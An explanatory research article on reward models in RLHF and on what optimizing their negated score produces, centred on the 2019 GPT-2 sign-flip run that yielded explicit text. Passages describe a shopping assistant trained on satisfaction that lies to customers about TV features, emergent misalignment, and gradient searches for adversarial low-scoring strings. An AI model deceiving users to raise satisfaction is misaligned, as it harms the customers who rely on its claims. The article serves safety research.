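# What Maximizing the Negative of a Learned Human-Preference Model Produces

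## Learned preference models and what it means to negate one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judges. People compare thousands of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot, a second neural network, using the reward model's scores on far more responses than people could grade. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described an early application to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They gathered at most 60,000 human labels for a task, then had the reward model score two million outputs.

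A learned preference model gives each response a numerical score, so negating the model only requires flipping the sign of that score. It is hard to predict what an optimizer will produce when it maximizes the negated score, because the model learned from people who were choosing among ordinary responses and were never asked what the worst possible response would be.

### From choices to scores

Developers ask raters to choose between responses because numerical ratings proved unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues first tried a scale from 1 to 10, but careful raters used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the changing outputs. Picking the best response from a small set avoids both problems. Some developers now have a prompted language model choose instead, which is cheaper.

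To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. As Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, it comes from the rating of players by the results of their matches. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

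P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. A gap of one point gives 73 percent, two points give 88, and five points give more than 99.

The network that computes r is usually a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it returns a single number where it used to predict the next word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard training loss for one comparison:

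loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. When the rejected response scores much higher, the loss grows about as fast as the gap between the scores. Training adjusts the network until the average loss over all the comparisons is small.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted choice. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of −9 therefore means nothing by itself, and zero does not mark a border between good and bad. Developers choose where to put zero. For InstructGPT, the chatbot precursor that *Training language models to follow instructions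 with human feedback* (2022) describes, OpenAI shifted the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero.

Multiplying r by minus one reverses every predicted preference. If the original model gave A a 90 percent chance of beating B, the negated model gives it 10 percent. The negated reward is therefore a consistent Bradley–Terry model of an imaginary rater whose preferences are the reverse of the real raters'. Because this follows from algebra alone, it holds both for pairs that people compared and for pairs that nobody would have thought to show them, where the original score was a guess.

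Even on familiar text, a preference model predicts human choices only roughly. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and its reward models were right 69.6 percent of the time when predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such accuracy measures how often the model ranks outputs correctly and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Sun argues that an optimizer needs only the right order. That seems correct for a search with no other constraint, since the size of the gaps doesn't change which output ranks lowest. The gaps matter when another objective or constraint competes with the score, as nearly always happens in practice.

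### Training against the score

The policy is the network being trained. It starts as a copy of an ordinary language model, called the reference model. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Without a constraint, the policy drifts away from the kind of text people compared, until the score no longer reflects anyone's opinion. Ziegler and colleagues show samples from an unconstrained run in which a sentiment classifier rewarded cheerful continuations of a story. The policy wrote strings of repeated adverbs that scored high but contained no sentences.

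The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a cost for producing outputs that the reference model finds improbable. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. Then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over responses y that the policy writes

and training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

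The KL term is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model would rarely write. The weight β scales the penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose the policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference model would write one time in a million. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is about 13. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the penalty for that response is 1.3 points of reward, which is enough to matter. Anthropic used β = 0.001 for the assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which makes the penalty negligible, at about a hundredth of a point.

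The KL penalty also helps preserve qualities that people weren't asked to judge. Ziegler and colleagues asked people only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The comparisons gave their reward model little training signal about the value of coherence, because nearly all the text people compared was already coherent.

Negating the reward and leaving the rest alone means maximizing −r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ). The policy now looks for low scores and still pays for unnatural text. (In the 2019 accident with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one bug flipped both signs.)

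### Three operations that people call inversion

The first operation, just described, maximizes the negated reward. It does not retrain the reward model, so the model keeps everything it learned, including its errors, and only the direction of the search changes.

Another way to invert a preference model is to swap the labels, marking the worse response in each pair as the preferred one, and train on the result. Exchanging "chosen" and "rejected" in the loss is equivalent to changing the sign of r, so a network trained on unlimited data with every pair swapped would learn the negated score up to a constant. Real experiments swap a small set of pairs of one kind and leave the network to generalize. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) retrained a strong public reward model on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer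 marked as chosen. The retrained model scored the harmful answer higher in 86 to 97 percent of test pairs from seven other fields, but lost only about five points on a general benchmark that includes mathematics and factual accuracy. Training on swapped labels can therefore reverse how a model ranks harmful answers while leaving most of its other rankings intact. Negating the original score would have ruined the benchmark result too, because it reverses every ranking, including that of arithmetic answers.

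Researchers also use reinforcement learning to maximize the score of a harm classifier, a model that estimates how offensive or dangerous a text is. They do this for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can find the faults. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) trains one language model to write questions for a chatbot and rewards it when the chatbot's reply is offensive. Before reinforcement learning, the model's questions drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, they did so over 40 percent of the time. Because a harm classifier is built to recognize harmful text, searching for text it scores as harmful is more reliable than searching for text that a general reward model scores lowest. But the classifier detects only a narrow range of bad text and does not flag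 a reply that is merely false or useless.

The effect of a sign error in a preference model depends on which question the raters answered. Some reward models are close to harm classifiers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic showed people pairs of replies, asked which was more harmful, and trained a model to give the more harmful one the lower score. Maximizing the negative of that score favors harmful replies, or at least what the raters took to be harmful, because the instructions didn't define the word. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that models trained only on choices of the more helpful reply did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply in Anthropic's red-teaming data, so their negatives would do better than chance. A helpful answer to a dangerous request is harmful, so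 the negated helpfulness score favors a refusal.

### Three senses of "worst"

Arguments about negated rewards often slide between meanings of "the worst output", and much of the disagreement seems to come from there.

In the narrowest sense, the worst output is the one that a particular reward model scores lowest, and anyone who has the model can search for it. Reward models do not all share the same lowest-scoring output. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the same question, and the rankings differed sharply even between models from the same developer.

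"Worst" can also mean the output that people would judge most harshly after reading it carefully and with the relevant facts in hand. A preference model's scores can differ sharply from that judgment. In one of Anthropic's test cases, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is fluent and detailed but gets the number of electors wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the preference models strongly favored the fluent answer, although the researchers considered it worse. Negating the reward therefore ranks the honest answer higher on that pair. Some of the mismatch comes from the human ratings, because some raters answer without having much of an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed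 the least consistent raters from their data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Finally, the worst output may be the one with the worst consequences, which depend on who reads it and what they do next. A toxic paragraph that does damage in a customer chat is useful as training data for a toxicity detector. OpenAI ran into this problem while building InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers at first marked whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

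Text that scores high can still have bad consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the immediate satisfaction of simulated customers. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the value of the customers' purchases fell. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the available models had the feature, when none did. A reward model trained on immediate satisfaction scores such a lie high because it pleases the customer, so a search for low scores moves away from it. This gives some reason to doubt that the lowest-scoring texts are the most damaging, but the evidence is limited because the customers were language models and the stakes were small.

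### Four predictions

People who think about negated rewards expect one of four results.

1. The search finds what people would judge worst. This is plausible because good reward models do track quality in cases where the difference is subtle: before its retraining, the Llama-based model that Puri and Prakash studied scored sound advice above plausible but harmful advice in all 799 of their test pairs.

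2. The search finds what raters penalized most visibly. Raters work from short instructions and obvious cues, and the audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) found that most of the workers behind a widely used Anthropic data set took "harmful" to mean something racist, violent or illegal.

3. The search finds nonsense. Most possible strings of text look nothing like what people compared, so their scores are extrapolation, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves expected that flipping the reward alone would usually give incoherent text.

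4. The search produces a generally malicious character. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning too.

More than one of these could be true, at different settings of β or for different reward models, and telling them apart takes some care. A policy that writes obscenities may have found what people judge worst, or only what raters were instructed to punish. A lethal drug dosage in calm, polite prose would be better evidence that the search tracks considered judgment, because nothing in its tone or wording would be penalized. Evidence of a malicious character has to come from tasks where the policy was not trained on the negated reward,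 because on the training task a policy that has only learned to get low scores would look much the same.

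## The GPT-2 training run with a flipped sign

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of a learned reward, and the training run finished while the researchers slept. The resulting policy wrote fluent, sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues describe the accident in one paragraph near the end of their paper, and people who argue that a sign error could be catastrophic have cited it since.

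### The task and the instructions

The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that the team had already fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generated 24 more, about a sentence. Labelers read the excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one.

The instruction sheet told labelers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied. It also told them to treat "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as strongly negative and not to choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude", so they were supposed to prefer neutral text to a cheerful sex scene. The labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written rules did not completely define the task.

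A refactor, meant to reorganize the code without changing what it does, introduced the bug. The policy then quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, no matter how innocent the excerpt was. The researchers discovered this after training had finished.

### Which signs must have changed

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Taken literally, this would change the intended objective, r − β·KL, to −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for writing text to which the reference model assigns low probability. That should have produced gibberish, but they report in the same paragraph that training was "still regularizing towards natural language".

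There are only four combinations to consider:

| Score | KL term | What training favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +r | −β·KL | happy, natural text (the intended objective) |
| −r | −β·KL | low-scoring, natural text (the reported result) |
| +r | +β·KL | high-scoring, unnatural text |
| −r | +β·KL | low-scoring, unnatural text (the literal reading) |

Only the second row fits, and two sign flips can produce it if "the reward" means the whole objective. The paper uses "reward" both for r, the reward model's output, and for the "modified reward" that the algorithm maximizes, which is the sum of r and the KL term. Flipping the sign of the KL term in r − β·KL gives r + β·KL. Flipping the sign of the whole expression then gives −r − β·KL. The KL term has changed sign twice and is a penalty again, while r has changed sign once.

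This is a reconstruction, since the paper does not explain it explicitly. It would explain the remark that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text". Negating the whole objective turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, which is enough to make the output incoherent. If this is what the remark means, it gives little support to the prediction that low-scoring text is nonsense, because the nonsense would come from the reversed penalty.

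For the sentiment task, the team used a controller that adjusted β during training to hold the KL near 10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), but it could not have corrected a reversed penalty. Each adjustment multiplies β by a factor between 0.98 and 1.02, so β can never change sign. As the policy drifted past the target, the controller would have made the problem worse by raising β, and with it the bonus for drifting. At the maximum rate, β grows about fiftyfold in 200 adjustments.

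The code OpenAI released does not settle the matter, because it covers only a simpler form of training and a smaller GPT-2. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) goes through that code almost line by line and does not mention the bug, but it does show where such a mistake could happen. The program computes a KL term for each token, adds the reward model's score at the last token, and passes the combined list to the learning algorithm. A stray minus sign after that addition would flip the sign of every value in the list.

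Sign errors like this are easy to make. The Hugging Face walkthrough leaves out the minus sign on the KL term, so code that followed it literally would reward drift. The reward model's loss formula in Ziegler and colleagues' paper also lacks a minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would teach the model to give the chosen continuation the lowest score. The experiments worked, so the errors are presumably only in the write-ups.

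Developers have since moved to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training reasoning models, to no KL term at all, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. Without a KL term, a sign error in the objective reverses only the score, and no penalty keeps the text natural.

### Why explicit text

The opposite of a happy continuation could have been a despairing or cruel one. The labelers spent most of their effort judging mood, but the policy converged on the category singled out in their instructions.

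A likely reason is how the reward model turns labelers' choices into scores. It computes the probability that a labeler picks one of four options as e^r for that option divided by the sum of e^r over all four. If the other three score 0, an option with a score of −2 should win about 4 percent of the time, and one with −5 about 0.2 percent. A gloomy continuation wins now and then, since after a gloomy excerpt all four may be gloomy. Labelers also disagreed about mood. On this task two of them picked the same continuation only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. But they were supposed to reject an explicit continuation every time unless all four were explicit. With so few exceptions, training had more reason to keep lowering the score for explicit text than for gloomy text.

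This explanation assumes that labelers in this run chose among four options. The paper refers to "very low ratings", which would fit the 1-to-10 scale that the team tried first. If the accident happened then, labelers may simply have given explicit text the lowest rating.

The published training procedure gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, on a scale where the original model's text averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the bug negated the whole objective, this penalty became a bonus of +1, which the policy could have received by leaving periods out of that range. It wrote explicit text instead, which suggests that the reward model scored this text more than one standard deviation below average. The inference fails if the sign changed before the program applied the penalty.

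The KL penalty left plenty of room for explicit text. If a policy writes only explicit continuations, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, its KL from that model is −log of the share of explicit text in the reference model's output. A KL of 10 nats corresponds to a share of one in 22,000. If the flipped run had the usual 10-nat target, the policy could therefore write only explicit text, even after excerpts that GPT-2 would have continued that way once in 22,000 tries. Racy material was also familiar to a model trained on novels, and one of the original model's samples printed in the paper includes a line about a "sexy little dress".

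The same bug would presumably have looked different on the team's other tasks. In one, labelers chose the most vividly descriptive continuation and had no rule about offensive content, so a flipped run might have produced vague, abstract prose. In news summarization, labelers were told to mark down invented facts and altered quotations, so a flipped run might have produced fluent but false summaries. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, much of what a sign error produces depends on what labelers were told to reject.

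### Were people still labeling?

Ziegler and colleagues trained models both offline and online. In offline runs, people judged only text from the original model, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In online runs, people kept judging the policy's latest output, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. The team used both methods for the sentiment task and does not say which one the run with the flipped sign used.

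The run was probably online. The authors suggest that a labeler could have stopped it, which makes sense only if labelers were seeing its output. They also say they initially believed online data collection would be crucial, although it made no difference to quality on this task.

If the run was online, the labelers' disapproval would have made the result worse. Early on, when only some continuations were explicit, each rejection would have trained the reward model to score explicit text low, and the flipped sign would have made low-scoring text the policy's target. Later, when all four continuations were explicit, labelers still had to pick one. Their choices would have trained the reward model to recognize the least objectionable explicit text, and the policy would have moved toward the rest. The online system also collected comparisons that mixed two continuations from the policy with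 two from the original model. It could add these to the training data, so the reward model would have kept learning to score explicit text below ordinary text. It would thus have become most accurate on the kind of text the policy was writing. No source confirms that this happened.

An online run also needs labelers throughout, because the program pauses whenever the number of labels falls behind schedule. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's shorter account of the project, gives the typical wait for a label as about 30 minutes. So people may well have been reading obscene continuations for hours while the researchers slept. The labelers worked through a contractor, Scale AI, whose interface returned one of four numbers for each question, none of which meant that something had gone wrong.

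OpenAI proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord as a remedy. *ep. 81. What Toyota Can Teach Us About AI Automation* explains that any worker who noticed a defect could pull the cord to stop the production line. Such a cord would very probably have ended this run early, but it only works if the fault is obvious to someone who sees a few sentences at a time. Subtler problems in the same project were missed, and OpenAI reports that drops in label quality were often discovered only after a run was complete. An automatic check might also have worked here, because the mixed comparisons measured how often people preferred the policy to the original model, and that figure should have fallen toward zero in the flipped run.

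Monitoring during training has since become a larger concern. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a two-week pause, OpenAI announced closer monitoring of models in training. The stated aim was to avoid losing control of the models, which is a different problem from catching a coding error such as a flipped sign.

### How bad was "maximally bad"?

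Ziegler and colleagues reasonably call the result "maximally bad output", in contrast to the gibberish they expected from a sign error. The policy produced readable text that broke the strictest rule on the instruction sheet, whatever the starting point. This is evidence that a negated reward does not always lead to nonsense, at least when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary language.

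The phrase "maximally bad" goes too far as a claim about what people would judge worst on reflection. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by the accident, one participant replied that the output was "nowhere near maximally bad". That seems right. A sentence of fiction can be far more disturbing than a sex scene, and no single sentence of fiction can do much damage. The researchers who trained the model also say that it "optimized for negative sentiment", but the behavior they describe is explicitness, and they acknowledged in their own instructions that explicit text can be cheerful. It is not known whether the continuations were happy, miserable or violent.

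The accident best fits the prediction that maximizing a negated reward finds what raters penalized most visibly. The evidence is thin because it comes from one run, which the same team described twice in almost the same words without publishing samples or measurements. "Only content of this form" could mean every continuation or nearly every one. The case is also unlikely to be typical, since the team reported it because it surprised them. Another participant in the forum discussion had trained systems on a reversed objective by mistake many times and said that the systems failed to learn, a kind of failure that papers rarely report.

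The accident would be fairly easy to repeat deliberately. OpenAI released its offline training code and some of the human labels, so a researcher could train a reward model on those labels, freeze it, and reverse its score while keeping the KL penalty. If the policy still produced explicit text, the original labels would be enough to explain the accident. If it produced miserable text instead, the live labeling would look like the cause.

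## What a reward model scores lowest

OpenAI never published scores from the run with the flipped sign, so outsiders can't check whether explicit text got that reward model's lowest scores. With a public reward model, anyone can look for the lowest scores without using a policy. Christian and colleagues did this for their ten models by scoring every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

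### Every token in the vocabulary

Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All ten were based on language models from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and control tokens. The researchers scored every token, so they were certain to find each model's lowest-scoring one-token answer.

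Two small models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based one put "love" at the top. Its lowest tokens were mostly words for rape and murder, slurs and profanity. The Llama-based one put "freedom" at the top, and its lowest tokens were mostly fragments of code, with ".assertFalse", a command from software testing, in last place. The other models add to the variety:

| Model | RewardBench rank, January 2025 | The twenty lowest tokens |
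| --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 31 | violence, slurs, profanity |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 19 | mostly code, with a few words for gay people, jihadists and rape |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 17 | violent and sexual crime |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 10 | code, drugs, and places in the news such as Syria and Crimea |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | assault and slavery, but also "semesters", "airlines" and "glanced" |

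In six of the ten models, most of the twenty lowest-scoring tokens are profanities or words for violence, sex or bigotry. This partly supports the prediction that a search for low scores finds what raters penalized most visibly. But a model can rank high on the benchmark and still have lowest-scoring tokens that make little sense, as the 27-billion-parameter model does.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the harm words in the smaller Gemma model reflect training for harmlessness, and the code in the Llama model reflects training for helpfulness. This looks doubtful because Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later mention, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that the developer trained a "love" model and a "freedom" model, apparently these two, on the same preference data. The base model can't be the whole explanation either, because the same developer's larger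 Llama model has crime at the bottom, with no code there. What scores lowest may depend on training details that nobody chose deliberately.

### Crowding at the low end

In all ten models the scores have a positive skew, which means most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. One model is nearly symmetric, with a skewness of 0.07, and the others range from 0.44 to 1.76. In the small Gemma model, the best token is about seven standard deviations above the average and the worst only about three below it. This may do little harm in ordinary training, because the policy moves toward high scores, where the model separates answers well. Negating the reward moves the policy toward low scores instead, where many answers have nearly the same score.

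The 22 lowest-scoring tokens in the small Gemma model, which include "pathologist", lie within 0.38 points of one another. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that a person would choose "pathologist" over the lowest-scoring word, a word for rape, only 59 percent of the time. Three tokens tie for last place. Scores in this range come in steps of a sixteenth of a point, presumably because the program stored them at low precision, so rounding partly determines which token ranks last.

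Eight of the ten models also distinguish less finely among unpleasant words, such as "bad" and "horrific", than among pleasant ones, such as "nice" and "wonderful". On a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), these models' scores rose more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items. The researchers had each reward model score those items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

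They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2:

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two reward models, on average | 0.55 | 78% |
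| A reward model and people, on average | 0.29 | 65% |
| The 100 items people rate highest | 0.19 | 60% |
| The 100 items people rate lowest | 0.08 | 54% |

Among the things people rate lowest, the models' ranking matches people's only slightly better than chance would. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it much higher.

Some of this weakness may come from the human data. The website's users are volunteers who don't represent any population, they see pictures that the models don't, and a few items had appeared in only six comparisons. The question also matters, because jealousy and genocide are both wrong answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?", and a model that has learned to recognize wrong answers has no particular reason to rank them by how terrible they are. A negated reward has the same limitation, though, because the low end of the scale is a ranking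 of failed answers.

### Why "best" is not the inverse of "worst"

The researchers repeated the search with two variants of the question, one asking for the "best" thing ever and the other for the "worst". Some tokens score high on one question and low on the other, as they would if the models treated the questions as opposites, but many score low on both and a few score high on both. Those that score high on both include "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own.

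A token can score low because it names something bad when the question asked for something good, or because it is a bad answer to any question. Subtracting a token's score on the "worst" question from its score on the "best" question removes most of the second effect. When Christian and colleagues did this, the lowest tokens in every model were words such as "war", "cancer", "abuse" and "genocide", and the code and nearly all the slurs disappeared from the bottom of the rankings.

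The models contain a fairly good record of what people consider terrible, but negating a single score is a poor way to extract it. Asking for the worst thing and then maximizing the ordinary score works better. In a search over short strings, the small Gemma model scored "regret" and "despair" highest as answers to the "worst" question. The lowest-scoring answers were fragments of code combined with words for Jewish people, whereas a simple reversal of the scale would have put "love" or "joy" at the bottom.

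Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad responses partly because developers normally ask raters which response is better. They cite an experiment by Shafir and colleagues in which people choosing between two holidays looked mainly at the attractions when asked which they preferred, and mainly at the drawbacks when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues did not test their suggestion by training a reward model on raters' choices of the worse response.

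### Penalties by association

Adding a token's scores for the "best" and "worst" questions shows which tokens a model scores low regardless of the question. In the small Gemma model, fourteen of the twenty lowest-scoring tokens are ordinary names for ethnic, religious or sexual groups. "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians" score lowest, and "Germans" and "Whites" are also among the twenty.

None of these words is an insult, and raters are unlikely to have objected to the words themselves. The low scores probably come from the kinds of replies in which the words appear. Hateful replies tend to mention the group they attack, and raters reject those replies. If neutral or friendly mentions are rarer in the data, a group's name becomes a good predictor of rejection, and the reward model lowers the score of any text that contains it. Classifiers for hate speech have a similar fault and react to words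 such as "Muslim" and "mosque" in harmless sentences. Association would also explain why "ransomware" scores so low, and why one model has "Republicans" and "Democrats" among its lowest twenty tokens. This explanation is a conjecture, because the developers documented their training data poorly.

These penalties can differ greatly from what people think. EloEverything users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. For "human sexual activity", the ranks were 45 and 5,913.

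Text can score low without being hateful. A sentence that attacks a minority and one that only mentions it may both score low, and single-token scores can't show how well a reward model separates the two. A policy trained to maximize the negated reward could gain some of it just by mentioning subjects that the reward model associates with rejected replies.

### Longer strings

There are too many possible twenty-token strings to score them all, so for longer answers the researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find text that breaks chatbots' safety training. It starts with an arbitrary string and uses the reward model's gradient, which indicates how small changes in the input would affect the score, to propose replacements for individual tokens. It then keeps swapping tokens in search of a lower score, without changing the string's length.

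Christian and colleagues ran this search on the small Gemma model, whose lowest single tokens were words for violence, which scored as low as about −9.6. One of the lowest two-token strings still referred to the rape of children, and it scored −11.3. The lowest three-token strings were mostly meaningless code and scored about −12.5. Longer strings reached −16 to −17 and consisted of function names, programming symbols and control tokens. One of the searches for these longer strings started from a list of words such as "love", "hope" and "joy".

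The scores of the longest strings are not strictly comparable with those of single words, because the researchers dropped "in one word" from the question for the longest strings, and a reward model's zero point can shift between prompts. The three-token strings, however, were scored as answers to the original question. There, the model predicts that a person would choose "Hitler" over a three-token scrap of code about 95 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of real people.

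This is the best direct evidence for the prediction that a search for low scores produces nonsense. Even a reward model that strongly penalizes violent words gave its lowest scores to gibberish once the search could use a few tokens. But the search covered only one model. It also changes tokens one at a time and can get stuck, so it would have trouble assembling a fluent, abusive paragraph even if that paragraph scored below −17. A policy under a KL penalty would also rarely write such code.

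### Why the low end is mostly guesswork

The way developers train a reward model explains much about which answers it scores lowest. Suppose people compare a good answer with a clumsy one, and the same good answer with a monstrous one, and choose the good answer both times. Training lowers the scores of both bad answers. Once a bad answer trails the good one by five points, the gradient on its score is less than 1 percent of its maximum, so training barely lowers the score further. If nobody compared the clumsy answer with the monstrous one, nothing in the data determines which of them scores lower.

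Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, similarly criticizes labels that record only which answer won. They don't show the margin, so training can penalize a good answer that narrowly lost in the same way as a terrible one. Dorka instead trains on absolute ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which raised the RewardBench score from 83.6 to 91.2 with the same 8-billion-parameter base model. This does not seem to have fixed the lowest scores, because the model with "semesters" and "airlines" near the bottom uses Dorka's method. Absolute ratings still come from ordinary answers, so they provide little information about how to score strange ones.

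Comparisons also don't show where answers become unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a system relying on comparisons may pick the least bad of many unacceptable answers. They let human or automated labelers reject every option, which gives the scale a fixed point. In a test on film review sentiment, this reduced such failures by 70 percent.

A little mathematics shows what the low scores represent. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* starts from the result that, when chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the score that fits the comparisons best is

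r(y) = log(P_chosen(y) / P_rejected(y)) + a constant

where P_chosen(y) is the probability of answer y among the chosen answers and P_rejected(y) its probability among the rejected ones.

 

This formula accounts for the penalties by association. If a group's name appears in 1 percent of chosen answers and 3 percent of rejected ones, a model with no other information would lower the score of any answer containing it by log 3, or about 1.1 points. The formula also shows why the scores for code are unpredictable. JavaScript almost never appears in either the chosen or the rejected answers to a question about the greatest thing in the world, so both probabilities are close to zero and the data provide almost no information about their ratio.

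The low end also depends on how developers pick the rejected answers, which is the main subject of *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). Suppose raters agree perfectly and the chosen answer is always the best of four samples. Let F be the share of ordinary answers that an answer beats. If the rejected answer is a random sample, the ratio is 4F³ and the ideal score is log 4 + 3 log F, which can't rise above 1.4 but falls without limit as F approaches zero. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of four other samples, the ideal score is 3 log(F / (1 − F)), which is symmetric around zero and has no limit in either direction.

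In theory, either method can separate terrible answers from poor ones, but in practice the data contain too few terrible answers. Among 77,000 random rejected answers, only about 77 would come from the worst thousandth. Picking the worst of four answers would raise that to about 300, spread over many unrelated prompts. Neither method provides examples of text that the language model never writes.

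Where the comparisons give little guidance, a reward model's scores reflect what it inherited from its base model. In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data with identical settings. The Llama models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma models favored words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In the earlier study, eight of the ten models gave more common words higher scores as answers to the "greatest" question, which is another trace of the base model. A search for low scores would therefore tend to find rare words, for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

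Reward models' low scores for slurs and violence probably come from preference training. Christian and colleagues listed the tokens to which the Gemma language models gave the lowest probability as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions. These lists contained foreign words and junk, but not the taboo words that many reward models score lowest.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, found that their base reward model ranked about a quarter of its own training pairs in the wrong order. Their correction method treats any raw score outside the range from −2 to 2 as potentially unreliable and restarts the estimate from a random value inside that range. This may be sensible in ordinary use, but a search for the lowest score favors the very low scores that the method discards.

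### Do one-word answers tell us anything?

Developers train reward models on whole replies, so strange scores for a single token, especially a piece of code, are not surprising. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers limit what they can conclude.

The objection is partly right. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues expanded the three questions to 54 and got consistent results, but those results concern words for human values and don't test which responses score lowest. The searches over longer strings did test low-scoring text, but only in one model and with text nobody would write. One-word answers are good evidence of where an unrestricted search would go, but much weaker evidence of how a reward model ranks two bad, fluent paragraphs.

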